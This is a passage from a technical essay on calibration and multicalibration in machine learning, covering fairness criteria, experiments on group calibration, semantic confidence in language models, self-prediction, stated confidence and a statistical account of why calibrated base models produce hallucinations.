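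A penalty on size removes the exceptions. Suppose training chooses both the network and its size to minimize the squared loss plus α/(k + 2) per node, as a company might if larger models cost more to run. The extra nodes for a correction then add α to the penalty, and the correction lowers the squared loss by at least β², so β² ≤ α + ε at whatever size training selects. That size never needs to exceed (k + 2)/α nodes.

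Without the penalty, this method of proof can't bound the number of unlucky sizes much more tightly. Błasiok and colleagues show this with juntas, functions that depend on only a few of their inputs. For example, 101 voters each toss a coin to choose between two candidates, and a model predicts the winner from 100 of the votes. The remaining vote is independent of the prediction but has a correlation of 0.04 with the outcome, so an auditor that uses only that vote exposes an error. The same is true for every model that uses 100 votes or fewer, so there are 101 unlucky sizes for an error of 0.03. The upper bound at that error is about 1,100. In general, juntas can have at least k/(6π²α) unlucky sizes, and the upper bound for them is k/α. Networks may have far fewer, but proving this would require some property of networks other than their ability to absorb a correction.

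### What the theorem guarantees in practice

With 1,000-node auditors and α = 0.01, there may be up to 1,002/0.01 = 100,200 unlucky sizes. A more careful count gives about 25,000, because always predicting 0.5 achieves a squared loss of 0.25. Błasiok and colleagues argue that engineers choose sizes more or less arbitrarily, so they are unlikely to hit an unlucky one. For a size chosen at random from the first 100 million, the chance would be at most about 0.1 percent, even using the larger count.

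The guarantee is weak for small groups. At the other sizes, a network with the lowest possible loss has a multicalibration error of at most √0.01 = 0.1. If a group makes up 1 percent of the data, the error its auditor measures can't exceed 0.01, even when every prediction in the group is completely wrong. That is already within the bound, so the theorem guarantees nothing about this group.

Keeping the average error in such a group below 10 points requires a multicalibration error of 0.001. With the correction used in the proof, that means α = 10⁻⁶ and up to a billion unlucky sizes. A larger correction, shifting the group's predictions by the full 10 points, lowers the loss by 0.01 × 0.1² = 10⁻⁴, so α = 10⁻⁴ is enough, with about 10 million unlucky sizes. But training would then have to bring the loss to well within 10⁻⁴ of the best possible value, which nobody can check for a real network.

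The theorem also provides no way to choose k, and it assumes unlimited data and computing power. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026), in *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration*, call it non-constructive because it doesn't identify the auditors against which a particular network is multicalibrated. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that the theorem may be most relevant to models that go through their training data only once, but applying it to them still requires assuming that training gets close to the minimum.

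They have other reasons, besides the gap between theory and training, to warn against concluding from the theorem that fairness comes free. Multicalibration is only one notion of fairness, and it protects only groups that an auditor can identify from the input. Race, for instance, may be missing from the data and impossible to infer fully from what is recorded. In the bank example, if nothing on the application form distinguishes group A from group B, no model trained on the form can do better than predicting 0.7 for everyone. They advise anyone who wants to protect particular groups to consider collecting more data, adding inputs or changing the architecture. They do see one practical benefit. Correcting miscalibrated predictions for a group also lowers the loss, so a team that cares only about the loss has no reason to object.

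### Group calibration and other fairness criteria

Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, give another way to bound calibration error within groups, by comparing a model's loss with that of the best predictor that knows both the input and the person's group. For squared loss, they prove that the average gap between the model's predictions and the observed rates within groups is at most 4√Δ, where Δ is the model's excess loss over that predictor. Within a single group that makes up a share p of the population, the gap is at most 2√(Δ/p), so this guarantee also weakens for small groups. They also show that the square root is necessary in the worst case. In the bank example, Δ is 0.01 and the bound on the average gap is 0.4, while the actual gap is 0.1.

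This bound applies to a single model of any kind, with no exceptions for unlucky sizes, but it is useful only if the model is nearly as good as the ideal predictor. The network-size theorem does not need that assumption.

Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt also prove that a model with low excess loss violates two other common fairness criteria, independence and separation, whenever the groups have different rates of the outcome and the outcome is partly unpredictable. Independence requires the same average score in every group. Separation, in the version they measure, requires people with the same outcome to have the same average score in every group. For example, applicants who will repay should get the same average score in groups A and B.

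The bank's original model, which gives everyone 0.7, satisfies both criteria. The corrected model satisfies neither, because applicants from group A who will repay now get 0.8 and those from group B get 0.6. The average violation of separation is 0.095, which equals the lower bound the paper proves for an ideal predictor. So the change that lowered the loss and fixed calibration within the groups also created the difference in scores.

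The same conflict arose in a public dispute in 2016. The news organization ProPublica reported that a widely used score for predicting whether defendants would reoffend had different false positive rates for Black and white defendants. The company behind the score replied that the score was calibrated by race. Both claims can be true. Other researchers have proved that exact calibration and separation are incompatible unless the outcome is equally common in each group or prediction is perfect.

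Hébert-Johnson and colleagues defend calibration with an example. A forecaster predicts an 80 percent chance of rain every day in one city and a 20 percent chance every day in another, and it rains on 8 days out of 10 in the first city and 2 out of 10 in the second. Sunny days in the first city got worse forecasts than sunny days in the second, but this doesn't show that the forecaster treated the first city unfairly, because nobody could have known in advance which days would be sunny.

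This defense works for weather because the rates are not in dispute. Lending and criminal justice are harder cases, since past unfairness may have caused the different rates, or the data on them may be biased. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues set such biases aside and aim only to prevent the learning algorithm from adding new ones. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt conclude that calibration is a suitable fairness standard only where one would already expect ordinary machine learning to be fair, given enough data.

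Their experiments match the theory. They trained logistic regression on census data for 48,842 people to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. Even without sex or race as an input, the share of people who earned that much was the same across groups, within the margin of error, in every tenth of the score range. With more training data, the differences between groups at the same score shrank, but the violation of separation did not.

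### When networks need correcting

Błasiok and colleagues knew of no experiments measuring how multicalibrated large networks are. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) ran a broad set of such experiments in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, with models of up to 90 million parameters. They used nine datasets: five of tables, such as census and credit records, two of images and two of text. For each dataset they defined between 10 and 20 overlapping groups, such as Black women, married people over 60 or online comments that mention Muslims. Every group contained at least 0.5 percent of the data. They compared ordinary training with two multicalibration algorithms, which they ran more than 40,000 times on the tables and about 1,700 times on the images and text. They also tried isotonic regression, a standard correction that adjusts predictions without changing their order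 and doesn't use the groups.

Their main measure was the calibration error in the worst group, using a version of ECE that smooths the predictions instead of sorting them into bins. Some typical results on test data were:

| Model and task | No correction | Better of the two multicalibration algorithms | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small neural network, medical visits | 0.086 | 0.076 | 0.089 |
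| Logistic regression, medical visits | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.097 |
| Naive Bayes, medical visits | 0.287 | 0.104 | 0.122 |
| DistilBERT, toxic comments | 0.060 | 0.043 | 0.032 |
| ResNet-56, product reviews | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.078 |

On tabular data, models that were calibrated overall tended to be about as well calibrated within groups as the special algorithms could make them. The differences in the table for the small neural network and logistic regression are within the variation between runs. Naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats its inputs as independent, was badly calibrated at first, and the algorithms improved it a lot.

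The small neural network's error on medical visits was still 0.086 in the worst group, compared with 0.024 overall. Part of the difference may be sampling noise, because this dataset has only 11,000 households and the smallest permitted group would contain about 55 of them. Noise also limits the correction algorithms, which need data from a group to fix its predictions.

The clearest exception among the tabular datasets was a set of Texas mortgage applications, where the multicalibration algorithms reduced the worst group's error by 0.03 to 0.07 even for neural networks and logistic regression. Hansen and colleagues suspect that the task was harder, so the models were less well calibrated to begin with. The settings that worked best for the worst group reduced the neural network's accuracy by about 2 percentage points, because they required holding back 40 percent of the training data. This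 exception matters because lending is the use that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues had in mind.

The better of the two algorithms reduced the worst group's error in five of six experiments on images and text. For a vision transformer that looked for tumors in tissue samples, the error fell from 0.07 to 0.02. This result seems to be the opposite of what the network-size theorem would suggest, since larger networks should be able to account for more groups. Hansen and colleagues think these networks may not have captured the relevant groups internally. Another possible reason is the gap between training and test loss that makes some image classifiers overconfident.

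The results for isotonic regression support the second explanation in at least one case. For DistilBERT, a small language model fine-tuned to detect toxic comments, isotonic regression reduced the worst group's error by more than either multicalibration algorithm did. Isotonic regression ignores the groups, so it can only correct errors that they have in common. Much of the worst group's error was therefore ordinary miscalibration, not specific to that group. For the ResNet trained on product reviews, isotonic regression helped much less than the multicalibration algorithm, so more of that error probably differed between groups.

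### Calibration across languages

Languages are a natural test for language models because an auditor needs very little computation to recognize which language a text is in. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave eight families of models multiple-choice questions in more than 100 languages and took the probability of the chosen answer as the model's confidence. On a set of exam questions in 15 languages, the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA3 had an ECE of 4.6 percent in English and an average of 23.1 percent in the other languages. Seven of the eight models had a lower ECE in English, and the eighth, Olmo 3, had an ECE of about 28 percent in both English and the other languages.

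The exact size of the gap is doubtful. In Chinese, LLaMA3 had an average confidence of 23.2 percent and an accuracy of 23.1 percent, with about equal confidence in its right and wrong answers. Its ECE should then be small, but the paper reports 41.9 percent. The average confidence is also below 25 percent, which is the minimum for the most probable of four answers if they share all the probability. The model must therefore have given some probability to other words, so the confidence scores partly measure how well it followed the format.

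LLaMA3 still did better in English on other measures. Its average confidence was 2.5 points below its accuracy in English and 6.7 points below it in other languages. Its confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones much better in English. Zhou and colleagues also found a gap between English and other languages when they scored the multiple-choice answers in two other ways, and when the model wrote its answers freely.

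The gap was smaller for models with broader training data. Qwen2.5, trained on text in 29 languages, had an ECE 5.5 points higher outside English than in English. For Qwen3, trained on 119 languages and twice as much text, the difference was 1.6 points. This fits the earlier point about rare errors. If a language makes up 0.01 percent of cases and the model's confidence in it is off by 20 points, correcting the error lowers the average squared loss by only 0.0001 × 0.2², or four millionths.

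But almost all of these models had gone through post-training, so the results don't show how well calibrated their base models were. Post-training can produce such a gap by itself. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) tested models on two benchmarks, one covering 29 languages and the other 42, and found that fine-tuning on widely used languages could make a model much more confident in rarer ones with little or no gain in accuracy. A clean test would compare base models trained on different mixtures of languages.

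### One predictor for many losses

Multicalibration also makes predictions useful for decisions that nobody had in mind during training. Suppose the bank earns $1 when a customer repays a loan and loses $3 when the customer doesn't. It should lend only to people with more than a 75 percent chance of repaying. If the model predicts 0.7 for everyone, the bank makes no loans and no profit. With the simple rule "lend to group A", it earns 0.8 × $1 − 0.2 × $3 = $0.20 per loan on average. The corrected predictions, 0.8 for group A and 0.6 for everyone else, lead to the same loans and the same profit.

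If the loss on a bad loan later falls to $2, the threshold drops to 67 percent. With the original model, the bank now lends to everyone and earns an average of only $0.10 per applicant, because the loans to group B lose money. With the corrected model, it still lends only to group A and earns $0.20 per applicant. The bank only has to change the threshold, not retrain the model.

A predictor is called an omnipredictor if, for any loss in a broad family, choosing the best action given its predictions does about as well as the best rule in some comparison class, even if that rule was designed for that loss. Błasiok and colleagues credit 2022 work by Parikshit Gopalan, Adam Kalai and others with proving that a multicalibrated predictor is an omnipredictor for every loss that is convex and Lipschitz in the action. The Lipschitz condition again rules out abrupt changes.

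Suppose a competing rule c sets how much to lend to each applicant, and the predictor is perfectly multicalibrated against c. Then among all the applicants for whom the predictor outputs v, the amounts set by c are uncorrelated with repayment. Repayment has only two possible values, so the average amount must be the same for those who will repay as for those who won't. With a convex loss, replacing these amounts with their average can't raise the expected loss. c therefore does no better than lending everyone in this set the same amount. The best such amount depends only on the share who will repay, which is v, so the bank can work it out from the prediction alone.

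This result once seemed to be evidence that ordinary training wouldn't produce multicalibration. As Błasiok and colleagues explain, training minimizes one loss, while an omnipredictor has to compete on every loss in the family. Their theorem avoids this problem by comparing the network only with much smaller ones. Except at unlucky sizes, a network that minimizes squared loss is approximately multicalibrated against these smaller networks, so it can also compete with them on the other losses.

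Weaker forms of group calibration support fewer decisions. According to Globus-Harris and Livni Navon, a predictor that is calibrated overall and multiaccurate, like the bank's second model, is an omnipredictor only for a more restricted family of losses. They also describe a stronger form, level-set multicalibration, which requires predictions to remain correct even among cases that share both a prediction and a value of the auditing function. Its guarantees cover more decisions than those of ordinary multicalibration.

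## Calibration of whole answers in language models

The classifiers in the previous sections output one probability for each possible outcome. A language model outputs probabilities for the next token, but its users want to know whether the whole answer is right. The same answer can also have many wordings.

### Four kinds of confidence

When researchers write about a model's confidence, they may mean any of four quantities:

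- The next-token probability is what the network outputs directly.
- The string probability is the product of the next-token probabilities over a complete answer.
- Semantic confidence is the share of the model's sampled answers that carry its most common meaning.
- Stated confidence is a figure such as "80%" that the model writes when someone asks how sure it is.

Suppose that, when asked for the capital of France, a model gives these answers with these probabilities:

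| Answer | Probability |
|---|---|
| Paris | 0.30 |
| It's Paris | 0.25 |
| The capital of France is Paris | 0.15 |
| It's Rome | 0.20 |
| Rome | 0.10 |

Three of the strings mean Paris, and their probabilities add up to a semantic confidence of 0.70, though no single string has a probability above 0.30. If we treat "It's" as one token, it is the most likely first token, at 0.45, and it can lead to either city. The 0.70 therefore can't be determined from the first token or any one string alone. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) points out that grouping the samples by meaning removes the effect of paraphrase.

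Calibration on tokens doesn't guarantee calibration on meanings either. Next-token calibration pools all the places where the model gives a token the same probability, so overconfidence about city names can cancel out underconfidence about prepositions, as the errors for the bank's two groups did.

Another problem with string probabilities is that they shrink with length. If every token in a thousand-token answer has a probability of 0.99, the whole string has a probability of about 0.00004, whether or not the answer is correct.

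### Early tests of what models know

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested whether Anthropic's base models, with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, could judge their own knowledge. To avoid the problem of paraphrase, they used multiple-choice questions answered with a single letter. In this format, the largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of questions, and calibration generally improved with model size and with a few worked examples in the prompt. Calibration got much worse when "none of the above" replaced one of the options. The models seemed better at comparing specific answers than at judging whether any of them was right.

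For open questions, Kadavath and colleagues had the model write an answer and then asked it whether that answer was true or false. They called the probability it gave to "true" P(True). P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually near 50 percent without examples in the prompt, but reasonably calibrated with 20 examples. On short-answer tasks, the model judged its answers better when it also saw several of its other attempts at the question.

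"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" also describes training models to predict, from the question alone, how often they would answer correctly. The training data came from 30 sampled answers to each trivia question. The 52-billion-parameter model's predictions were well calibrated on new trivia questions, but often weren't on other tasks. For instance, they were uniformly too low when the model had to guess the missing last word of a passage. The experiment shows that a base model can learn to predict its success on familiar kinds of questions, but this skill needed its own training, so it didn't come free.

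### The argument for semantic calibration

Nakkiran and colleagues asked whether base models are calibrated on the meanings of open-ended answers without any such training. Let p(z | x) be the probability that the model answers question x with the string z, and let B be a function that assigns each string to a meaning. The probability of meaning k is

π(k) = Σ p(z | x), summed over all strings z with B(z) = k.

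The model's semantic confidence is the largest of these probabilities. The model is semantically calibrated if, for every v, its most common answer is correct on a fraction v of the questions where its semantic confidence is v. Their argument that base models should have this property has three steps, and they prove only the first in full.

They begin by showing that semantic calibration is equivalent to local loss optimality, the condition from the earlier theory of classifiers, for a particular set of adjustments. Each adjustment multiplies the probability of every string with the most common meaning by the same factor eᵗ and then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. The number t may depend on v but on nothing else. If the most common meaning is correct on a fraction a of the questions with confidence v, the adjustment changes the expected cross-entropy on those questions by

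−at + ln(1 − v + veᵗ).

At t = 0 this expression is zero and its slope is v − a. It is convex in t, so if v equals a, no value of t lowers the loss. If v and a differ, a small t with the opposite sign to v − a lowers it. For a model that is 70 percent confident and 60 percent accurate, the best t is −0.44, which lowers the loss by 0.023 nats. This is the same reduction as for a classifier with two outcomes, and it doesn't depend on how many tokens the answer contains.

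Nakkiran and colleagues then assume that a base model has already made every adjustment that is easy for it to learn. The network-size theorem for multicalibration gives this assumption some support, but it concerns what slightly larger networks can represent, not what training finds. The assumption also has to hold on each question set separately. Nakkiran and colleagues note that this amounts to multicalibration, with the question sets as the groups. They find this plausible because pretraining text is varied and the question sets are easy to tell apart.

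The assumption is less likely to hold for kinds of questions that are rare in the corpus, since correcting errors on them barely lowers the average loss. Training pushes the model much more strongly toward a correction that also helps on many other kinds of text.

The last step concerns which adjustments are easy. An adjustment applies to complete answers, but the model has to carry it out one token at a time. To do so, it must multiply the probability of each possible next token by

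1 − g + geᵗ,

and rescale, where g is the probability that an answer continuing from that token will end up with the most common meaning. In the example, suppose the model needs to lower its confidence in Paris from 0.70 to 0.60. The first token "Paris" should fall from 0.30 to 0.26, while "It's" should rise from 0.45 to 0.48, because it often leads to Rome. After "It's", the probability of "Paris" should then fall from 0.56 to 0.45. The model can make these changes only if it can tell, before it finishes the answer, where each opening is likely to lead.

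Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit can compute the adjusted probabilities from the original ones and the values of g. Like the network-size theorem, this result shows that a network could make the adjustment, but not that it will learn to. The values of g describe the model's own answers, so finding them doesn't require knowing which answer is correct.

Together, the three steps imply that a base model should be semantically calibrated on questions where it can easily predict the distribution of its own answers before it starts writing. This applies only to calibration on the most common answer, because calibration on the full distribution of answers would involve a set of adjustments too large for the model to learn efficiently.

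### Tests on base models and their fine-tuned versions

To test this, Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, from families including Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama. They used four sets of questions: school mathematics (GSM8K), mostly competition-level mathematics (OpenMathInstruct-2), trivia (TriviaQA) and difficult factual questions (SimpleQA). Each prompt contained five examples in one of three styles: a word or short phrase, a full sentence, or step-by-step reasoning followed by an answer. They sampled 50 answers to each question. Simple text processing extracted the final answers to most of the mathematics questions, and another language model extracted and grouped the rest. They measured calibration error with a smoothed version of ECE.

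Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a phrase or a sentence. Models with under a billion parameters were about as well calibrated as large ones, and a model's accuracy did not predict its calibration error. This differs from the multiple-choice results of Kadavath and colleagues, where larger models were better calibrated. The result still fits the argument, because a small model can be good at predicting its own answers even if many of them are wrong.

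Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence. The most informative comparison used three versions of one 7-billion-parameter Mistral model: the base model, a version with supervised fine-tuning, and a version with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. This is what one would expect if the loss caused the difference, because supervised fine-tuning still minimizes cross-entropy, a proper loss, and DPO doesn't. But the comparison covers only one model, and DPO differs from supervised fine-tuning in its data as well as its loss.

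Nakkiran and colleagues have changed how they word this finding. In their November 2025 abstract, they wrote that "RL instruction-tuning" systematically breaks calibration. In the abstract for ICLR 2026, they attribute the damage to "instruction-tuning procedures" in general. The new phrase covers DPO better, since DPO is not strictly reinforcement learning. Read literally, it also covers supervised fine-tuning, which is less harmful according to both the Mistral comparison and the theory.

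### Why step-by-step reasoning breaks calibration

Base models were calibrated on sets of mathematics questions when they answered immediately, but not on the same sets when they reasoned before answering (chain-of-thought). The subject matter therefore did not cause the miscalibration.

The error was underconfidence. Suppose 30 of a model's 50 attempts at a problem reach the right answer, while slips in the other 20 lead to many different wrong ones. The right answer is by far the most common, but its semantic confidence is only 60 percent. On school mathematics, the most common answer was almost always correct, so accuracy was well above confidence.

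The model could lower its loss by shifting probability toward its most common answer. To do that, it would have to predict at each step which continuations lead to that answer, and on a hard problem it can't do so without working through the rest of the calculation. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that reasoning helps because it lets the model reach answers it could not have given immediately, which is also why it can't predict them at the start.

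Post-trained models that reasoned step by step were underconfident on school mathematics and overconfident on the harder problems. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) found that the stage of reasoning at which confidence is most useful depends on the post-training method.

### Testing the mechanism

If the explanation is right, calibration should be good wherever a model can easily learn to predict its own answers. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this on school mathematics with five Qwen2.5 base models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, in all three answer styles. They used LoRA, which trains a small number of additional weights and leaves the original network unchanged. They trained the LoRA version to match the original model's distribution of final answers directly after the question. For chain-of-thought answers, it had to predict the final answer without generating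 the reasoning.

They measured success by the KL divergence between the two distributions on 2,000 held-out questions. The original model was well calibrated where the divergence was low and poorly calibrated where it was high. The test needs only questions and the model's responses, so it could indicate miscalibration on questions that nobody has solved yet.

The evidence for the mechanism is still weak, because the test has only 15 data points from one family of models and one set of questions. Divergence was high only in the chain-of-thought cases and when the smallest model answered in full sentences. Most of the correlation therefore comes from the difference between reasoning and direct answers, and anything else that differs between those two styles could explain it. The smallest model's full-sentence answers are more informative, since they were hard to predict and poorly calibrated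 without any reasoning. A stronger test would vary how predictable the answers are within a single style.

### Predicting one's own answers without introspection

A model that predicts its own answers may only be predicting what any similar model would answer. Kadavath and colleagues checked for this with two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, which had the same architecture but different pretraining data. They trained both to predict their own success on trivia and then looked at the questions that only one of them got right:

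| | Only A answers correctly | Only B answers correctly |
|---|---|---|
| A's average predicted chance of success | 46.3% | 40.8% |
| B's average predicted chance of success | 40.9% | 47.7% |

Each model gave higher predictions for the questions it could answer itself, but only by about 6 points. The models had probably learned mostly how hard a question is in general. Kadavath and colleagues also trained each model on the other's record of successes. Model B predicted its own record better than A did, but the two predicted A's record equally well.

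Later studies conflict on whether models have special access to their own behavior. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one experiment in which models fine-tuned to predict their own behavior did better than other models fine-tuned to predict that same behavior. The experimenters concluded that the models had privileged access to their own internal states. Another group found that models are good at predicting any model similar to themselves, with no extra advantage for their own outputs. Behavior is strongly correlated across models, so a model can predict much of its own without knowing anything specific to itself. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) therefore proposes a stricter test, in which a model predicts only how its behavior differs from that of a typical model.

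Semantic calibration doesn't depend on how this dispute ends. The adjustments require a good estimate of the model's distribution of answers, which can come from either introspection or a general sense of which questions are hard.

### Stated percentages

*Strangers to Themselves* also argues that nothing in training selects for accurate self-models. The case of stated confidence supports this. When a passage in the training data includes "I'm 90 percent sure", a model minimizes the loss by predicting what the writer would say. Replacing the writer's percentage with the model's own accuracy would usually raise the loss, so pretraining does not directly train a base model to state percentages that match how often it is right.

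Measurements on base models agree. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six base models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. They compared the probabilities of the answer letters with P(True) and with stated percentages, and computed ECE over all four options for each question. The average errors across the six models were:

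| Kind of confidence | Average ECE, base models |
|---|---|
| Probability of the answer letter | 0.06 |
| P(True) | 0.10 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the stated percentages, because the probabilities of the answer letters can sum to at most 1, while the models stated a percentage for each option separately. A model that answered "65%" every time would have an ECE of 0.40, because only one option in four is correct. But the models also judged each option separately for P(True), and the error there was only 0.10. So the token probabilities of a base model can be a usable measure of its confidence even when the same model states poor percentages.

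### Long scientific answers

In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of confidence on much longer answers. They collected 685,000 responses to science and mathematics questions from 12 models, with ten samples for each prompt. The average length ranged from 286 tokens on simple arithmetic problems to 2,403 on graduate-level science questions. They left base models out of this experiment because those models did not follow the long-form task well enough.

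Only agreement among the sampled answers gave well-calibrated confidence. The models' stated percentages clustered at a few high values, and for many models P(True) was close to 1 for both right and wrong answers. A method that multiplies confidence scores across tokens gave almost every long answer a score near zero, as expected from a product of many numbers below 1.

Müller and colleagues present this as an extension of semantic calibration to complex reasoning. But Nakkiran and colleagues had found poor calibration when post-trained models reasoned through mathematics problems, which is much the same situation. The question format may explain part of the difference. On the multiple-choice questions, Müller and colleagues had the models judge each option separately as correct or incorrect, so wrong judgments couldn't scatter over many different answers. Such scattering made base models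 underconfident on school mathematics. The format doesn't explain the good results on arithmetic questions, where the models could answer with any number.

The two groups also summarized calibration differently. Müller and colleagues report the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins. This correlation would be perfect even if confidence were always 20 points too high. But they also support their conclusion with calibration plots, in which confidence matches accuracy well.

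In these results, agreement among samples is the most reliable of these signals for post-trained models, though it requires generating each answer several times. The results are not evidence that pretraining produced the calibration, because the models had all been trained further and the cross-entropy argument doesn't apply to all of that training. Agreement could also track accuracy simply because errors vary more between attempts than correct answers do. The method fails when a model repeats an error, and a mistake that appears in all ten samples gets a confidence of 100 percent.

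## Why a calibrated base model states falsehoods

A calibrated model can be wrong often. If its semantic confidence is 60 percent on some set of questions, its most common answer is false on 40 percent of them. Someone who reads a single false answer can't tell that the model gave it only a modest probability. Kalai and colleagues argue that some hallucinations, which are plausible falsehoods from a language model, follow from the same loss that produces calibration, even when the training text contains no errors.

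### Generating statements and classifying them

Their argument turns a language model into a classifier. It starts with a finite set of plausible texts, such as statements of people's birthdays, divided into valid texts V and errors E. The distribution of training texts, p, gives errors no probability. The model's distribution is q, so its error rate is q(E), the chance that a text sampled from the model is an error.

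The classification test contains valid texts and errors in equal parts. The valid texts come from p, and the errors come from E uniformly at random. The classifier accepts a text if q gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and rejects it otherwise. If the classifier is wrong on a share m of the test, then

q(E) ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here δ = |q(T) − p(T)|, where T is the set of texts that the classifier accepts, so δ is the difference between how often the model generates such texts and how often they occur in the data. The ratio |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. For example, a question about someone's birthday has one correct answer and 364 incorrect ones.

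The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. Each error the classifier wrongly accepts makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as large.

If B is the set of all rejected texts, the valid texts in B make up p(B)/2 of the test. The model generates texts in B with a probability of at least p(B) − δ. At most |V|/|E| of that probability can fall on valid texts, because each gets at most 1/|E|. The rest falls on errors. Adding the two cases gives the bound.

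Suppose birthday statements concern 1,000 people equally often, and the training data include the birthdays of 800 of them. The model memorizes those 800 dates. It has no information about the other 200 people's birthdays, so it gives all 365 dates equal probability for each of them. About 19.9 percent of its statements are false. As a classifier, it rejects every date for those 200 people, including the correct ones, so m is 0.1. The ratio |V|/|E| is 0.003 and δ is 0, so the bound is 19.7 percent.

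A model could avoid these errors by repeating only the 800 birthdays in its training data. These statements would then make up 100 percent of its output but only 80 percent of the data, so δ would be 0.2 and the bound would fall below zero. The model would also give zero probability to the other 200 true statements, which would make its cross-entropy infinite. A model that always answers "I don't know" also makes no errors, but its δ is 1 if that answer never appears in the data.

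### Why pretraining should make δ small

The case for a small δ is another use of the cheap-change test. Multiply the probability of every text in T by a factor s, then rescale all the probabilities to sum to 1. The expected cross-entropy changes by

−p(T) ln s + ln(1 − q(T) + s·q(T)).

At s = 1, the slope of this expression is q(T) − p(T), so δ is the size of the slope. If δ is not zero, an s slightly above or below 1 lowers the loss. The expression is the same as the one for semantic calibration, with s in place of eᵗ, and the best s lowers the loss by at least 2δ² nats.

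That saving is for a whole text, and with a δ of 0.1 it could be as little as 0.02 nats. Over 1,000 tokens, that is 0.00002 nats per token, far less than the difference between two training runs. As with semantic calibration, the model would also have to predict, before finishing a text, whether the text will belong to T. Kalai and colleagues assume that the model class can approximate the rescaling and that training finds it. The argument is therefore more convincing for short factual statements than for long documents.

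A small δ is also a weak requirement. Nearly everything generated by a model that gives every text the same probability is false, but its δ is zero because no text's probability exceeds the threshold.

### Facts that appear once

In the example, we know that the training data omit 200 people. For a real corpus, we would have to estimate how much is missing. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024), which the classification argument extends, uses Alan Turing's estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953. By this estimate, the chance that the next observation will be new is about equal to the share of past observations that occurred exactly once.

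Suppose a particular fact has probability r of being stated in each draw. It appears exactly once in N draws with probability N·r(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹, so it adds r(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ on average to the share of draws that are unique. The probability that it is absent from all N draws and then appears in the next one is r(1 − r)ᴺ. These two quantities are almost equal when r is small, and summing each over all facts gives the estimate.

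If 200 of 1,000 birthday notices are about people who appear only once, about 20 percent of future notices will be about people who haven't appeared before. A calibrated base model can only guess these people's birthdays, so it should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. This figure assumes that people come up as often in questions as in the data. If users asked only about obscure people, the error rate would be much higher.

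Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, state this bound for a model that responds to prompts. Each prompt has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the others, and the training data sometimes contain "I don't know" instead. Let sr be the number of prompts that the data answer exactly once, divided by the number of training examples N. With a probability of at least 99 percent, the error rate is at least

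sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any prompt. With sr = 0.2, 364 wrong dates and a δ of zero, a billion examples give a bound of 18.9 percent. A million examples give only 7.7 percent, because the allowance for sampling error is much larger.

Training can't depend on answers missing from the data, so the proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* can treat those answers as if they were chosen at random after training. The supplement also describes a calibrated model that makes hardly more errors than the bound requires. This model memorizes every answer it has seen. For other prompts, it outputs "I don't know" as often as that response appears in the data and otherwise outputs a random answer.

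Adding admissions of ignorance to the corpus does not stop a calibrated base model from stating falsehoods. A good predictor produces "I don't know" as often as the writers would, and that frequency depends on what the writers know rather than on what the model has learned. Someone who writes an obituary usually knows when the person was born, so a date nearly always follows the words "was born on". The model therefore minimizes its loss by predicting some date there, even if it has not learned the right one.

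The bound does not explain every hallucination. It gives no reason for errors about the capitals of countries, which appear many times in the data, and models rarely make such errors. But models are notorious for inventing book and article references, and the bound does not explain this because most publications appear in several places, such as their authors' web pages and library catalogs. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models may lack the capacity to store all these references.

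Other errors come from a poor fit between the model and the task. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 each time. The model receives this word in pieces such as "EEP" and "SEE", not as letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons before answering, spelled the word out and correctly counted one D.

### Which premises the result needs

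Assuming error-free data makes the result stronger, since real text contains mistakes that a model may also learn. Kalai and Vempala's more important assumption is that facts are arbitrary, meaning that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true given the training data. This is reasonable for what a stranger ate for lunch last Tuesday, but not for arithmetic, where a model can learn the rule and apply it to new numbers. They find no statistical reason for a model to make errors on such rule-based facts.

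Many facts lie between these extremes. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) studies unseen scientific statements that the data make plausible but do not settle. If each such statement has a 20 to 50 percent chance of being true, a model that proposes them will make one to four errors for every discovery. Under the original premises, it would make almost no discoveries.

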